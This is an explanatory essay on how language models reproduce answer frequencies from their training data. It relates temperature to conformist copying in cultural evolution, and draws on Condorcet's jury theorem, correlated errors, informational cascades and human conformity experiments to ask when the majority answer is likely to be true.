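# When copying the majority tracks truth in language model training data

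## What does it mean for a language model to copy the majority?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text one piece at a time. Its developers train it on a large body of text, the corpus, much of which comes from the web. People disagree, misremember and repeat one another's mistakes, so a corpus often contains incompatible answers to the same question. The answer a model gives depends partly on how often each answer appears in the corpus. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how ideas and habits spread as people and animals learn from each other, have worked on a similar problem for about fifty years. In their problem, a newcomer sees most of a group do one thing and the rest do another, and must choose between them. Much of their vocabulary and some of their mathematics also apply to language models.

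Bats can see, but many people believe they are blind. Suppose that 60% of the passages in a corpus that address the question "Are bats blind?" answer "No" and 40% answer "Yes". These shares are the corpus frequencies of the two answers. The figures are invented and real passages are less tidy, but the example is enough to follow one question from training to the moment a user asks it.

### What training does with a 60/40 split

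A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position in a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training in next-token prediction adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the tokens that actually come next receive more probability. It does this by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the corpus. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability near 1, and adds more the lower that probability was.

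After the words "Are bats blind?", the next token is "No" in 60 passages out of every 100 and "Yes" in the other 40. If the model gives "No" the probability q, its average loss at this point is

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

Near-certainty produces a high average loss here. With q = 0.99, the loss is tiny on 60 passages but about 4.6 on each of the other 40, for an average of 1.85. The average is 0.98 with q = 0.9 and 0.693 with q = 0.5. It reaches its minimum, 0.673, at q = 0.6, because the slope of the loss curve, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero only there and the loss rises on either side.

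The same result holds for any number of answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) expresses cross-entropy as a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the corpus frequencies. This is true whether or not the majority is right. If the 60% had said that bats are blind, the best value for "Yes" would be 0.6.

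Researchers who study cultural evolution use "unbiased copying" to mean adopting an answer with a probability equal to its frequency. For example, someone who asks one random passer-by a question and believes the answer is an unbiased copier.

Real models only approximate this ideal. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that matching the whole distribution of text exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. They argue only for an approximate match. If scaling some group of probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, training has not yet reached even a local minimum, and it should eventually make this simple correction if the model is flexible enough to allow it.

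Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) tested an even split in *Where Knowledge Collides*. They generated short biographies of 2,000 invented people, gave 1,000 of them a second biography with a different university or employer, and continued training four language models on these biographies. They had each model complete sentences about the people with two biographies. The average probabilities of the two rival answers, judged by their first tokens, were 0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL, 0.40 and 0.40 in Llama 3.2, 0.34 and 0.35 in OPT, and 0.37 and 0.37 in Qwen3, with the rest going to other tokens. Equal averages don't quite prove that the models copied by frequency, because a model that settled firmly on one answer at random for each person would produce them too. But Pham and colleagues worded each prompt in five ways, and for 49% to 69% of the people, depending on the model, each answer ranked first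 at least once, so the model had kept both answers for at least those people.

### Temperature and conformist copying

In everyday speech, someone who goes along with a 60% majority 60% of the time might count as a conformist. Cultural evolution researchers use the word more strictly. Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, give the example of a society in which 60% of people eat with chopsticks and the others use forks. A conformist newcomer has a more than 60% chance of taking up chopsticks. Conformist copying, then, means adopting the more common answer with a probability greater than its frequency. Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?*, use a standard formula for it:

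q = p^s / (p^s + (1 − p)^s)

Here p is the frequency of one option, q is the probability that the learner adopts it, and s is the strength of conformity. When s = 1, the formula reduces to q = p, which is unbiased copying. The majority option's share grows when s is above 1 and shrinks when s is between 0 and 1.

Language models have a setting, called the temperature, that does the same thing. The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The software divides every logit by the temperature T, exponentiates the results and rescales them to add up to 1. It then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. At T = 1, the model samples from the distribution it learned, as *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) explains. A lower temperature favours the tokens that were already probable, and a higher one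 makes the probabilities more even.

The link to conformity takes a few lines of algebra. A token's logit is the logarithm of its learned probability plus some constant c, the same for all tokens. For "No", with learned probability p, dividing by T and exponentiating gives

exp((ln p + c)/T) = p^(1/T) × e^(c/T)

"Yes" gets (1 − p)^(1/T) times the same factor, which cancels in the rescaling. What remains is

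q = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

This is the conformity formula with s = 1/T. For the bats, T = 0.5 gives s = 2 and q = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. As T approaches zero, s grows without limit and q approaches 100%. In that limit, which engineers call greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token. The table shows the chance of producing the majority answer for three sizes of majority.

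| Temperature T | Strength s | 51% majority | 60% majority | 90% majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 50.5% | 55.1% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 51.0% | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 52.0% | 69.2% | 98.8% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 54.0% | 83.5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 59.9% | 98.3% | over 99.9% |
| greedy decoding | no limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sampling at a moderate temperature barely changes how often a model gives an answer that has only a bare majority. Greedy decoding gives the majority answer every time, whether the majority is bare or nearly unanimous, so a user who sees only the output cannot tell which it was.

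Conformity in a person or a bird affects what the learner takes up, whereas temperature acts after learning is over and leaves the model's 60/40 split unchanged. A low temperature makes answers more accurate where the common answer is right and less accurate where it is wrong. Researchers have tested this by training models on contradictory text. Temperature can alter what later models learn only if the outputs enter a new corpus, which makes repeated rounds of copying possible.

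The derivation is exact only when the answer is a single token. Longer answers bring two complications. The simpler one is that the same answer can be worded in different ways. A model asked for the capital of France may produce "Paris" or "It's Paris", which are different strings with the same meaning. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) showed that such variants split an answer's probability, so the most probable string may not express the most probable answer. Suppose the 60% who say that bats can see are evenly divided between "No" and "Not at all", while the other 40% all write "Yes". At T = 1, the majority answer still gets 60%. At T = 0.5, the weights are 0.09 + 0.09 against 0.16, so the majority answer drops to 53%. Greedy decoding, which should follow the majority most closely, always produces the minority answer, "Yes".

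The other complication is that temperature applies to one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that this is not the same as applying the exponent to whole answers. In its example, the sequence "ab" has probability 0.40, while "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each. With an exponent of 2 on whole sequences, "a" is the likelier first token, because sequences starting with "a" have a total weight of 0.16 and those starting with "b" have 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. Token-by-token sampling at T = 0.5 instead squares the total probability of each first token, which is 0.40 for "a" and 0.50 for "b", so "b" is likelier. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) notes that the two procedures agree exactly on the final token of a sequence. The bat example works because its answer is a single token, which is also the final one. The formula should remain a fair guide for longer answers that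 diverge at a single token, such as two dates that differ only in the year, provided that everything after that token is nearly certain.

### Other copying strategies

Conformist copying doesn't depend on who gives an answer or what happens to people who act on it. Three other strategies use this information, and each resembles something developers do when they build a model.

Prestige bias is a preference for copying sources that others respect, whatever answer those sources give. *Evolutionary Thinking in Microeconomic Models* describes it as adopting the behaviour of people who receive a disproportionate share of other learners' attention or deference, and uses the investor Warren Buffett as its example. Developers do something similar when they weight an encyclopedia more heavily than a web forum in the training mix. A weaker form can appear even when developers don't weight the sources.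 In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on conflicting biographies of invented people, with five passages for each version. The model gave more probability to the version in newspaper style than to the one written like a novel in 64% of comparisons, and it preferred correct spelling to poor spelling in about 60%. Because each version had the same number of passages, copying by frequency alone would have given 50%.

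Payoff-biased copying means copying the behaviour that brings the best results, such as more food or money. Its counterpart is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training procedure makes highly rated answers more probable. The scores may come from a second model that imitates human preferences or from a program that checks mathematics and code. The parallel is loose, because a payoff-biased learner compares other individuals' results, while the model is scored on its own attempts, which is closer to trial and error. A single learner can combine strategies. *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions* reports that wild primates strongly favoured the more rewarding foraging techniques and also leaned slightly towards the rarer ones, with an average conformity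 exponent below 1.

Critical social learning is copying an answer, checking it against the world, and working out another one for oneself if it fails. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* describes it as social learning supplemented by individual learning. The nearest equivalent among language models is a model with tools, which can write a familiar solution to a programming problem, run the tests, and work out a different solution if they fail.

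### Where the analogy breaks down

Copying by frequency describes a base model, which has been trained only on next-token prediction. Most people use models that have had further training, and reinforcement learning does not aim to match frequencies. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question at T = 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share with how often that group was right. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated, so where about 70% of the samples agreed, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time. Many models with further training were overconfident. In one family examined closely, calibration held up fairly well after training on example answers, which still uses cross-entropy, but broke down after training on preferences between answers. Step-by-step reasoning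 could also disrupt calibration, even in base models. The good results come from trivia and mathematics questions, and Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect them on a test built around popular misconceptions. Because later training need not match frequencies, it can also help. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces misconceptions and conspiracy theories that base models pick up from the corpus.

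Models also generalise across questions, whereas the conformity formula treats each question separately. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Copying by frequency would put exactly 50% of the probability on the correct solution. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters put 59% on the correct one. When the errors all came from one consistent false rule, it put 49% there. The experiments suggest this is because a model can learn to predict the results of a consistent rule, right or wrong, but not random errors. This fits what cultural evolution research calls trait-based bias, in which learners prefer an option for its own properties. *Formalising prestige bias*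 gives the example of someone who picks larger tennis rackets no matter who owns them.

Generalisation matters most when the corpus contains few statements of a fact for the model to copy. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a base model should give false answers for at least about 20% of birthdays. The model gives a plausible date because it has learned what birthdays look like, not because most of the corpus gave the wrong date.

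The last difficulty is that a way of learning can be adaptive without favouring true beliefs. Kunst and Mesoudi explain that evolutionary researchers call a way of learning adaptive when it improves an individual's chances of survival and reproduction. A group that avoids a harmless mushroom loses a little food, but a group that eats a poisonous one loses members, so selection can favour learners who pick up the belief that a mushroom is poisonous even when it is harmless. A finding that conformity is adaptive therefore carries over to language models only where the advantage came from getting the answer right, as when one of two ways of opening a fruit really is faster.

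## When is the most common answer likely to be true?

A model that samples answers in proportion to their frequency in its training data is right as often as that data. With greedy decoding, it picks the most common answer instead, so its accuracy depends on how often the majority is right. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet studied how often jury majorities are right, and most later work starts from his theorem.

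### The jury theorem

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and an odd number of people, n, each choose one. Condorcet's theorem assumes that the people are competent, meaning that each has the same probability p of being right and p is above one half. It also assumes that their errors are independent, so learning that one person is wrong doesn't change the probability that anyone else is. If both assumptions hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with n and approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the judgments to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. Over many tosses, the share that land on the true side settles near p, so any p above one half is enough for a majority.

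With three people and p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated that this rises to 75.3% for 11 people, 92.6% for 51 and 97.9% for 101. Accuracy rises much more slowly with group size when p is close to one half. At p = 0.51, a majority of 101 is right only 58% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 74%.

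When p is below one half, the theorem implies that adding writers makes the majority less likely to be right. At p = 0.4, a majority of 11 writers is right 24.7% of the time, and a majority of 101 only 2.1%. Greedy decoding would therefore raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 98% on questions that 101 independent writers each had a 60% chance of answering correctly, but lower it from 40% to 2% where each had a 40% chance.

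The most common answer can be likely to be true even if some writers are less accurate than others. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that in a large group, whether the majority is right depends on the members' average accuracy. In a small group, how accuracy is distributed among the members also matters. Three people who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78% of the time. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, compare them with a group that has the same average accuracy. Two of its members are always right and the third is right 10% of the time, so its majority is always right.

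We can't tell from a count of answers whether the writers' average accuracy is above or below one half. Goodin and Estlund (2004) point out that a 60/40 split in a large electorate implies an average accuracy of either 0.6 or 0.4. The 60/40 split on bats would fit a corpus by fairly misinformed writers just as well as it fits one by fairly well-informed writers.

Someone who does know p can learn a lot from the count. Suppose a people give the majority answer and b people give the other one. The probability of this split is proportional to p^a (1 − p)^b if the majority is right, and to p^b (1 − p)^a if it is wrong. If both answers were equally likely at the outset, the probability that the majority is right is

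1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

where d = a − b. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) notes that only the absolute margin d matters here. At p = 0.6, a majority of 6 to 4 is right with probability 69%, and so is a majority of 51 to 49. A majority of 60 to 40 is right with probability 99.97%. The conformity formula uses only shares, so it treats 6 to 4 and 60 to 40 alike. A model that has matched the corpus frequencies has the same limitation, because a learned probability of 0.6 could come from ten passages or ten thousand.

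### More than two answers

When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win without a majority. List and Goodin proved this for plurality voting, in which the most common answer wins whatever its share. Their theorem still assumes that people answer independently, but each person only has to be more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one. The correct answer is then the most likely to win, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the group grows. If there are k possible answers and errors are spread evenly across the wrong ones, any accuracy above 1/k is enough.

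The table uses List and Goodin's figures to show what happens when each source is right 40% of the time and the other 60% is divided in different ways. Ties count as failures.

| Where the other 60% goes | 11 sources | 101 sources | 1,001 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 24.7% | 2.1% | almost 0% |
| Two wrong answers (35% and 25%) | 41.0% | 69.2% | 96.5% |
| Three wrong answers (30%, 20% and 10%) | 51.2% | 87.3% | almost 100% |

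The sources are equally accurate in every row, yet the most common answer goes from almost certainly false to almost certainly true. Scattered mistakes do little harm, even in large numbers, because no single wrong answer becomes the most common. If people who don't know the year of a battle guess, their guesses spread over decades, so a modest number of people who know the year can outnumber those who guessed any particular wrong one. But people who don't know the capital of Australia tend to guess its largest city, Sydney, and the same rule gives Istanbul for Turkey and Toronto for Canada. A coherent error is a false answer produced by one consistent wrong rule like this, and it can be more common than the truth even when many people know better.

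### Errors with a common cause

People who have never been in contact can still make correlated errors, which are mistakes they share more often than chance would produce. In *Independent Opinions?* (2013), Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that opinions with no effect on each other can be correlated because something else affects them all. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2012), they imagine a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to each other. The economists still read the same figures, which may make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theories. If one economist is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to be misleading, so the others are more likely to be wrong too.

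A standard formula shows how much they cost. With n independent sources, the share that are right varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If the average correlation between two sources' errors is ρ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Independent sources would give the same variance if there were only

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

of them. This is the effective number of sources. As n grows it approaches 1/ρ and stops there. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a thousand voters with a correlation of 0.1, who are worth about ten independent ones. A thousand documents would be worth the same, and a million would hardly add anything.

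A correlation of only 0.1 can make the majority much less reliable. For sources with an accuracy of 0.6, it means that when one is wrong, the chance that another is wrong rises from 40% to 46%. The majority of those thousand documents would then be right about 74% of the time, according to an approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) that puts the effective number into a normal distribution. If the documents were independent, their majority would almost always be right. Correlations can also be much higher than 0.1. Copies of a single passage have a correlation of 1 and count as one source, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine language models judging the same items were worth about two independent judges.

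Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that the jury theorem can survive some correlation. Arrhenius and Markström state his result as a lower bound on the probability that the majority is right:

P ≥ d² / (σ² + d²)

In this formula, d is the expected number of correct answers minus n/2, and σ² is the variance of the number of correct answers, including the covariances between sources. Positive correlations increase σ² and lower the bound, while negative ones raise it. For a thousand sources with an accuracy of 0.6, the bound is 98% if they are independent but only 29% if ρ = 0.1. The true probability can be far above the bound. For example, Arrhenius and Markström describe a group in which a bare majority is always right, although the members of that majority change from one question to the next. The bound for this group falls towards zero as the group grows.

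The guarantee approaches 1 only if the average correlation shrinks as the group grows. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2016) shows that this can happen in a social network where people influence their neighbours, provided the network is not too densely connected, because each newcomer is then correlated with a few people and nearly independent of the rest. The average correlation cannot shrink this way when everyone relies on the same few reports. Pivato cites a result by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that a crowd of any size is no more reliable than the small set of sources behind its opinions.

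### Easy and difficult questions

The average correlation doesn't show whether the common causes ever make most sources wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann address this by holding the common causes fixed. They define a problem as the question together with all the circumstances that affect more than one person's answer. Given the problem, people's errors are independent, but their accuracy varies between problems. A problem is easy if people are right more than half the time on it and difficult if they are right less than half the time. The majority of a very large group is almost always right on easy problems and almost always wrong on difficult ones. If 80% of the problems are easy and the rest are difficult, the majority's accuracy approaches 80% as the group grows.

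This can make a crowd less accurate than one of its members. In another of their examples, half the problems are easy, with an accuracy of 0.99, and half are difficult, with an accuracy of 0.49. One person is right 74% of the time. The majority of a very large group is right only 50% of the time, because it is certain to be wrong on the difficult problems, even though each person is only slightly more likely to be wrong than right on them. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones if accuracy is at least as likely to be above one half by any given amount as below it by the same amount. Their example violates this condition because accuracy is 0.49 on half the problems but never 0.51.

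The error correlation ρ alone can't determine how often the majority is right, as two invented corpora show. In both, the sources are right 60% of the time on average, their errors have a correlation of about 0.1, and the effective number of sources is the same. In the first corpus, accuracy is 75.5% on half the questions and 44.5% on the other half, so the majority of a very large number of sources is right on only half the questions. In the second, accuracy is 51% on three quarters of the questions and 87% on the rest, so the majority of a large enough number of sources is right on all of them.

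A single influential source can also decide the majority answer. Suppose that a fifth of all writers copy one encyclopedia and the others judge for themselves, each being right 60% of the time. When the encyclopedia is right, 68% of the writers are right, but when it is wrong, only 48% are. In a very large group of writers, the majority therefore agrees with the encyclopedia whether it is right or wrong. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) derives a general threshold for such influence, which is one sixth in this example. If fewer than a sixth of the writers copied the encyclopedia, the majority could be right even when the encyclopedia was wrong.

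### When people copy each other in turn

So far we have assumed that writers don't react to each other's answers. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) studied people who react rationally to each other's choices. In their simplest model, people take turns choosing between two options that are equally likely to be correct. Each person has a private piece of evidence, called a signal, which points to the correct option with probability p. They also see all earlier choices, but not the signals behind them.

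The first person follows their own signal, so the second can infer that signal from their choice. The second person makes the same choice if their own signal agrees, and tosses a coin if it disagrees, because the evidence is then evenly balanced. If the first two make the same choice, the third person joins them whatever their own signal is. The second person may only have tossed a coin, but the two choices together still outweigh a single opposing signal. The fourth person knows this, so they learn nothing from the third's choice and are in the same position as the third was. They make the same choice too, as does everyone after them, which is called an informational cascade.

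With p = 0.6, both of the first two people are right with probability 0.48. This is the sum of 0.36 for two correct signals and 0.12 for a correct first signal followed by a wrong one and a lucky coin toss. Both are wrong with probability 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28. In the remaining 24% of cases they disagree, their choices cancel out, and the third person starts afresh. The probability that the line eventually settles on the wrong option is therefore

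0.28 / (0.28 + 0.48) = 0.368

or about 37%. It hardly matters how long the line is, because after ten people the chance that no cascade has begun is below 0.1%. A person who ignored everybody else would be wrong 40% of the time, so the whole line gains about three percentage points over its first member. If 101 people with the same signals wrote down their own judgments without looking at anyone else's, the majority would be wrong only 2% of the time. Better evidence doesn't remove the gap. With p = 0.8, the cascade is still wrong about 14% of the time, while an independent majority of 101 practically never is.

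If a thousand people agree because of a cascade that began with the first two, the probability that they are right is 63%, but someone who arrives later might take their agreement for overwhelming evidence.

Cascades arise because people see others' choices but not the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if private signals were visible, even those of people who followed the crowd would add to the shared evidence, and a long enough run of opposing signals would change people's minds. Occasional public evidence also helps. In their calculations for p = 0.75, the line is in the correct cascade 81% of the time when no evidence becomes public. This rises to 86% with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 98% with ten. Even a public signal slightly weaker than one person's private evidence can break a cascade, because thousands of people may be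 agreeing on the basis of only two people's evidence.

The model is simplified, since real writers don't stand in a line, but Bikhchandani and colleagues report similar results when people see only their most recent predecessors or a running total of choices. They also cite In Ho Lee's result that people generally reach the correct action if they can choose from a continuous range instead of two options, because finer choices reveal more about what each person knows. This suggests that passages which give reasons or degrees of confidence are more informative than bare assertions. A corpus contains both, but counting how often an answer appears gives them equal weight.

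### A test for any question

Before trusting the most common answer to a question, it makes sense to ask whether a typical writer on that question is more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one. The evidence for this has to come from something other than the count, such as whether writers can see the answer for themselves or would suffer from getting it wrong. The judgment also depends on how broadly the question is classified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can be right about most questions of a broad type and wrong about most of a narrower type within it. Writers may be reliable on animals in general but not on those that feature in proverbs.

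The most common answer is more likely to be true when people arrived at it independently. Thousands of residents who say which side of the road their country drives on have each seen the traffic. People who give the height of a historical figure all depend on a few old records, so their agreement can be no more reliable than those records. If one writer being wrong makes it much more likely that the next is wrong too, the number of passages that agree is weak evidence that they are right.

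Finally, the most common answer is more likely to be true when people who don't know the answer would make different mistakes. They could give almost any date or telephone number, so the true one can be the most common even if only a small share of the passages give it. Asked for a capital city, they may well name the largest city, so the true answer needs a larger share to be the most common. On a yes-or-no question, all the errors are the same answer, so the true answer needs more than half.

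"Are bats blind?" does badly on all three counts. The phrase "blind as a bat" makes the wrong answer familiar, it reaches writers who have never met, and the question has only one wrong answer. The 60% majority in the invented corpus happens to be right, but the evidence for its answer comes from biologists who have studied bats' eyes and tested their vision.

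## When does following the majority pay, according to cultural evolution research?

The jury theorem takes each writer's accuracy as given. Cultural evolution researchers ask how the members of a group came to be right or wrong. In their models, each generation learns partly from its own experience and partly by copying the previous generation, so the majority in any generation depends on how earlier learners chose.

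Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson set out the case for conformity in 1985, and Henrich and Boyd extended it in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* (1998). Suppose one of two behaviours works better. People who learn from experience pick the better one more often than chance, and people who use the worse one are less likely to survive. Both processes make the better behaviour more common, so a newcomer who can't tell which one works can use how common each is as evidence.

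### One curve, two outcomes

Nakahashi, Wakano and Henrich (2012), in *Adaptive Social Learning Strategies in Temporally and Spatially Varying Environments*, give Boyd and Richerson's formula for the chance B that a learner adopts a behaviour with frequency p:

B = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The strength of conformity, D, ranges from 0 (unbiased copying) to 1. At D = 1, the learner looks at three people chosen at random and does what at least two of them do. With two options, this is close to sampling from a language model at a temperature of 0.67. B forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against p, lying below p when p is less than one half and above it when p is more than one half.

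| Share of the group using the better behaviour | Chance that a conformist adopts it (D = 1) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% |
| 90% | 97.2% |

Suppose 90% of villagers use the better of two fishing methods, and the other 10% use the one that works better at the lake where they grew up. A child who copies a random villager has a 10% chance of learning the wrong method, while a conformist child has only a 2.8% chance. But if the fish change their habits and the minority's method becomes the better one, the conformist child has a 2.8% chance of learning it, against 10% for the child who copies at random. Both effects grow over generations. If nothing else intervenes, six generations of conformist copying turn a 60% majority into 99.8%, whether or not the majority is right.

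Henrich and Boyd report that John Tooby raised the second case as an objection to the 1985 model, which did not include change over time. He argued that conformity strong enough to preserve differences between groups would also stop a newly useful behaviour from spreading.

A short calculation shows when this happens. Let a share k of each generation discover the new behaviour for themselves, while everyone else copies with D = 1. If q is the share still using the old behaviour, its share in the next generation is

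q′ = (1 − k)(3q² − 2q³)

The old behaviour survives only if q′ = q for some q above zero, which requires (1 − k)(3q − 2q²) = 1. The maximum of 3q − 2q² is 9/8, so the old behaviour dies out if k is more than one ninth. If k is 10%, the new behaviour stalls at one sixth of the population. With unbiased copying and the same 10% of discoverers, it would reach 88% after twenty generations and keep rising. The threshold for k is D/(8 + D), so weaker conformity is easier to overcome.

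### Differences between places and changes over time

Henrich and Boyd answered Tooby with a simulation in which the best behaviour varied across space and time. Several groups each lived in one of two environments, which could switch from one generation to the next. People copied the previous generation, tried to learn from experience, and sometimes moved to another group. Those with the wrong behaviour for their environment were less likely to survive. Genes determined how much people relied on copying and how conformist their copying was. Henrich and Boyd ran 152 simulations, each for 300,000 generations.

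Strong conformity evolved in most of the simulated environments. When the environment had a 98% chance of staying the same each generation, copying accounted for 67% of learning, and conformity was close to its maximum. When that chance was 70%, copying fell to 20% of learning but was still strongly conformist. Conformity collapsed only when the chance dropped below about 60%. Tooby's problem was less severe than it looked because people in the simulation copied only when their own evidence was inconclusive. When the environment changed often, most of them relied on their own evidence, so new behaviour could spread.

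The accuracy of individual learning had little effect on conformity over a wide range. Conformity stayed above 90% of its maximum when a person learning alone had between a 62% and a 94.5% chance of being right. Conformity was weaker below 62% because individual learning did little to make the better behaviour more common.

Nakahashi and colleagues modelled differences between places separately from changes over time and got a less favourable result for conformity. In their spatial model, each place had its own best behaviour, and a fixed share of people, m, moved every generation. Most residents had the right behaviour, but migrants kept bringing in wrong ones. If conformity carried no penalty, conformists took over whenever the penalty for individual learning exceeded m × s, where s is the penalty for having the wrong behaviour. With 20% of people moving and a 50% penalty for the wrong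 behaviour, individual learning could win only if its own penalty was below 10%.

In the models with change over time, every copier was wrong immediately after a change, and so was the majority. Conformists survived only in a fairly narrow range of conditions, usually alongside people who learned for themselves. Conformists became rarer still when Nakahashi and colleagues added learners who copied whichever behaviour had the highest payoff. In the spatial model, those learners never became established if comparing payoffs reduced fitness more than finding the most common behaviour did.

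The two studies probably disagree about change over time because Henrich and Boyd modeled groups that also exchanged migrants, in an environment that switched between the same two states. The models of change over time that Nakahashi and colleagues used for comparison had no migration, and old conditions never returned. The order of events also matters. In the spatial model, copiers learned before they moved and could not learn again, while individual learners learned after moving. When Nakahashi and colleagues removed this advantage, individual learners never evolved in that model.

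Across these models, conformity does well when wrong behaviours keep entering the population at a low rate, and frequent environmental change makes people rely less on copying of any kind. How much change conformity can withstand depends on the model, particularly on what other ways of learning are available and how much using them reduces fitness.

### More alternatives and more mistakes

Adding alternatives favoured conformity in both the spatial and the temporal models. Nakahashi and colleagues explain this with the learner who looks at three people. With two options, one person using the better behaviour is always outvoted. With more options, the other two may disagree with each other, and the learner then picks one of the three at random. If there are n options and the wrong ones are equally common, the chance of adopting the better behaviour becomes

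B = p[1 + (1 − p)(np − 1)/(n − 1)]

If the other behaviours are equally common, a conformist's chance of adopting the better behaviour is higher than the share of people who use it whenever that share is above 1/n, where n is the number of options. If 40% of people use the better behaviour, a conformist has a 35.2% chance of adopting it when there are two options, 44.8% when there are four and 48% when there are ten. In the spatial model, most of the benefit of having more options came from the increase from two to four. The benefit disappears if nearly everyone who is wrong makes the same choice, because the learner then effectively faces two options, as in the plurality version of the jury theorem.

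Nakahashi and colleagues also argue that mistakes in learning have the same effect as migration. People misremember a technique or misread what someone is doing, which introduces wrong behaviours even in a world that never changes, and conformity filters them out. They did not model this, and the argument works only for mistakes that remain in the minority. If most people made the same mistake, conformity would spread it.

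### Experiments on human conformity

Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016), in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, tested the prediction about the number of alternatives. They analysed data from 74 people, in groups of 5 to 11, who saw between two and six lines for three seconds and picked the longest. Participants then saw the real choices of the others in their group and answered again for money. They changed a little over 10% of their answers when there were two lines, and almost 30% when there were six.

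Muthukrishna and colleagues fitted a curve to these answers. With two lines to choose from, a person had an even chance of choosing a line if 75% of the others chose it. With six lines, 35% was enough. If 80% of the others chose a line, the chance of switching to it was 59% with two lines and 99.95% with six. The theoretical thresholds for an even chance are 50% with two lines and 17% with six, and they suspect the fitted thresholds were higher because people also relied on what they saw themselves. They count any sufficiently steep S-shaped response as conformist. By the stricter definition, copying an 80% majority 59% of the time is not conformity, so the evidence for conformity is much clearer with six options than with two.

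Group size made no detectable difference in the first experiment, but in the second, which used only two lines, each additional group member multiplied the odds of switching to the majority by 1.28. The second experiment also replaced up to 40% of the others' choices with random ones. Conformity stayed about the same until this noise reached 40%, when it weakened. Muthukrishna and colleagues had expected noise to strengthen conformity, because conformity is supposed to filter out errors.

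Abofol, Erev and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2023), in *Conformity and Group Performance*, tested whether conformity helps groups. Groups of three students chose between two buttons 100 times, with the majority deciding for the group. The better button won 7 points 90% of the time and lost 5 otherwise, while the other won 70% of the time. After round 60, the better button's chance of winning fell to 50% without warning, making it the worse one. In half of the 60 groups, a player who disagreed with the majority lost two points and those who agreed with it gained one.

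| | Correct choices, rounds 1–60 | Correct choices, rounds 61–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Students playing alone | 63% | 54% |
| Groups with no reward for agreement | 69% | 54% |
| Groups with a reward for agreement | 79% | 37% |

The harm after the change was statistically significant, but the ten-point gain before it was not (p = 0.146), so the experiment did not confirm that conformity helps in stable conditions. With only 30 groups of each kind, it could easily have missed a real gain, and the groups rewarded for agreement did significantly better than students playing alone. But a bonus for agreement gives people a reason to agree even when they don't treat the majority as evidence. Just after the change, a player in the minority was more than 60% likely to be right. Abofol and colleagues found that players in the ordinary groups then paid less attention to being outvoted, while those who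 earned a bonus for agreement did not.

People may learn from experience when the majority is worth following. In *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025) simulated learners who weighted cues such as others' choices and adjusted the weights after each reward. The learners gave others' choices less weight the faster the environment changed, and in very changeable environments many came to prefer the minority. They gave others' choices more weight when they moved between groups more often. Both results match those of the evolutionary models, although these learners acquired their strategies through rewards rather than genetic evolution.

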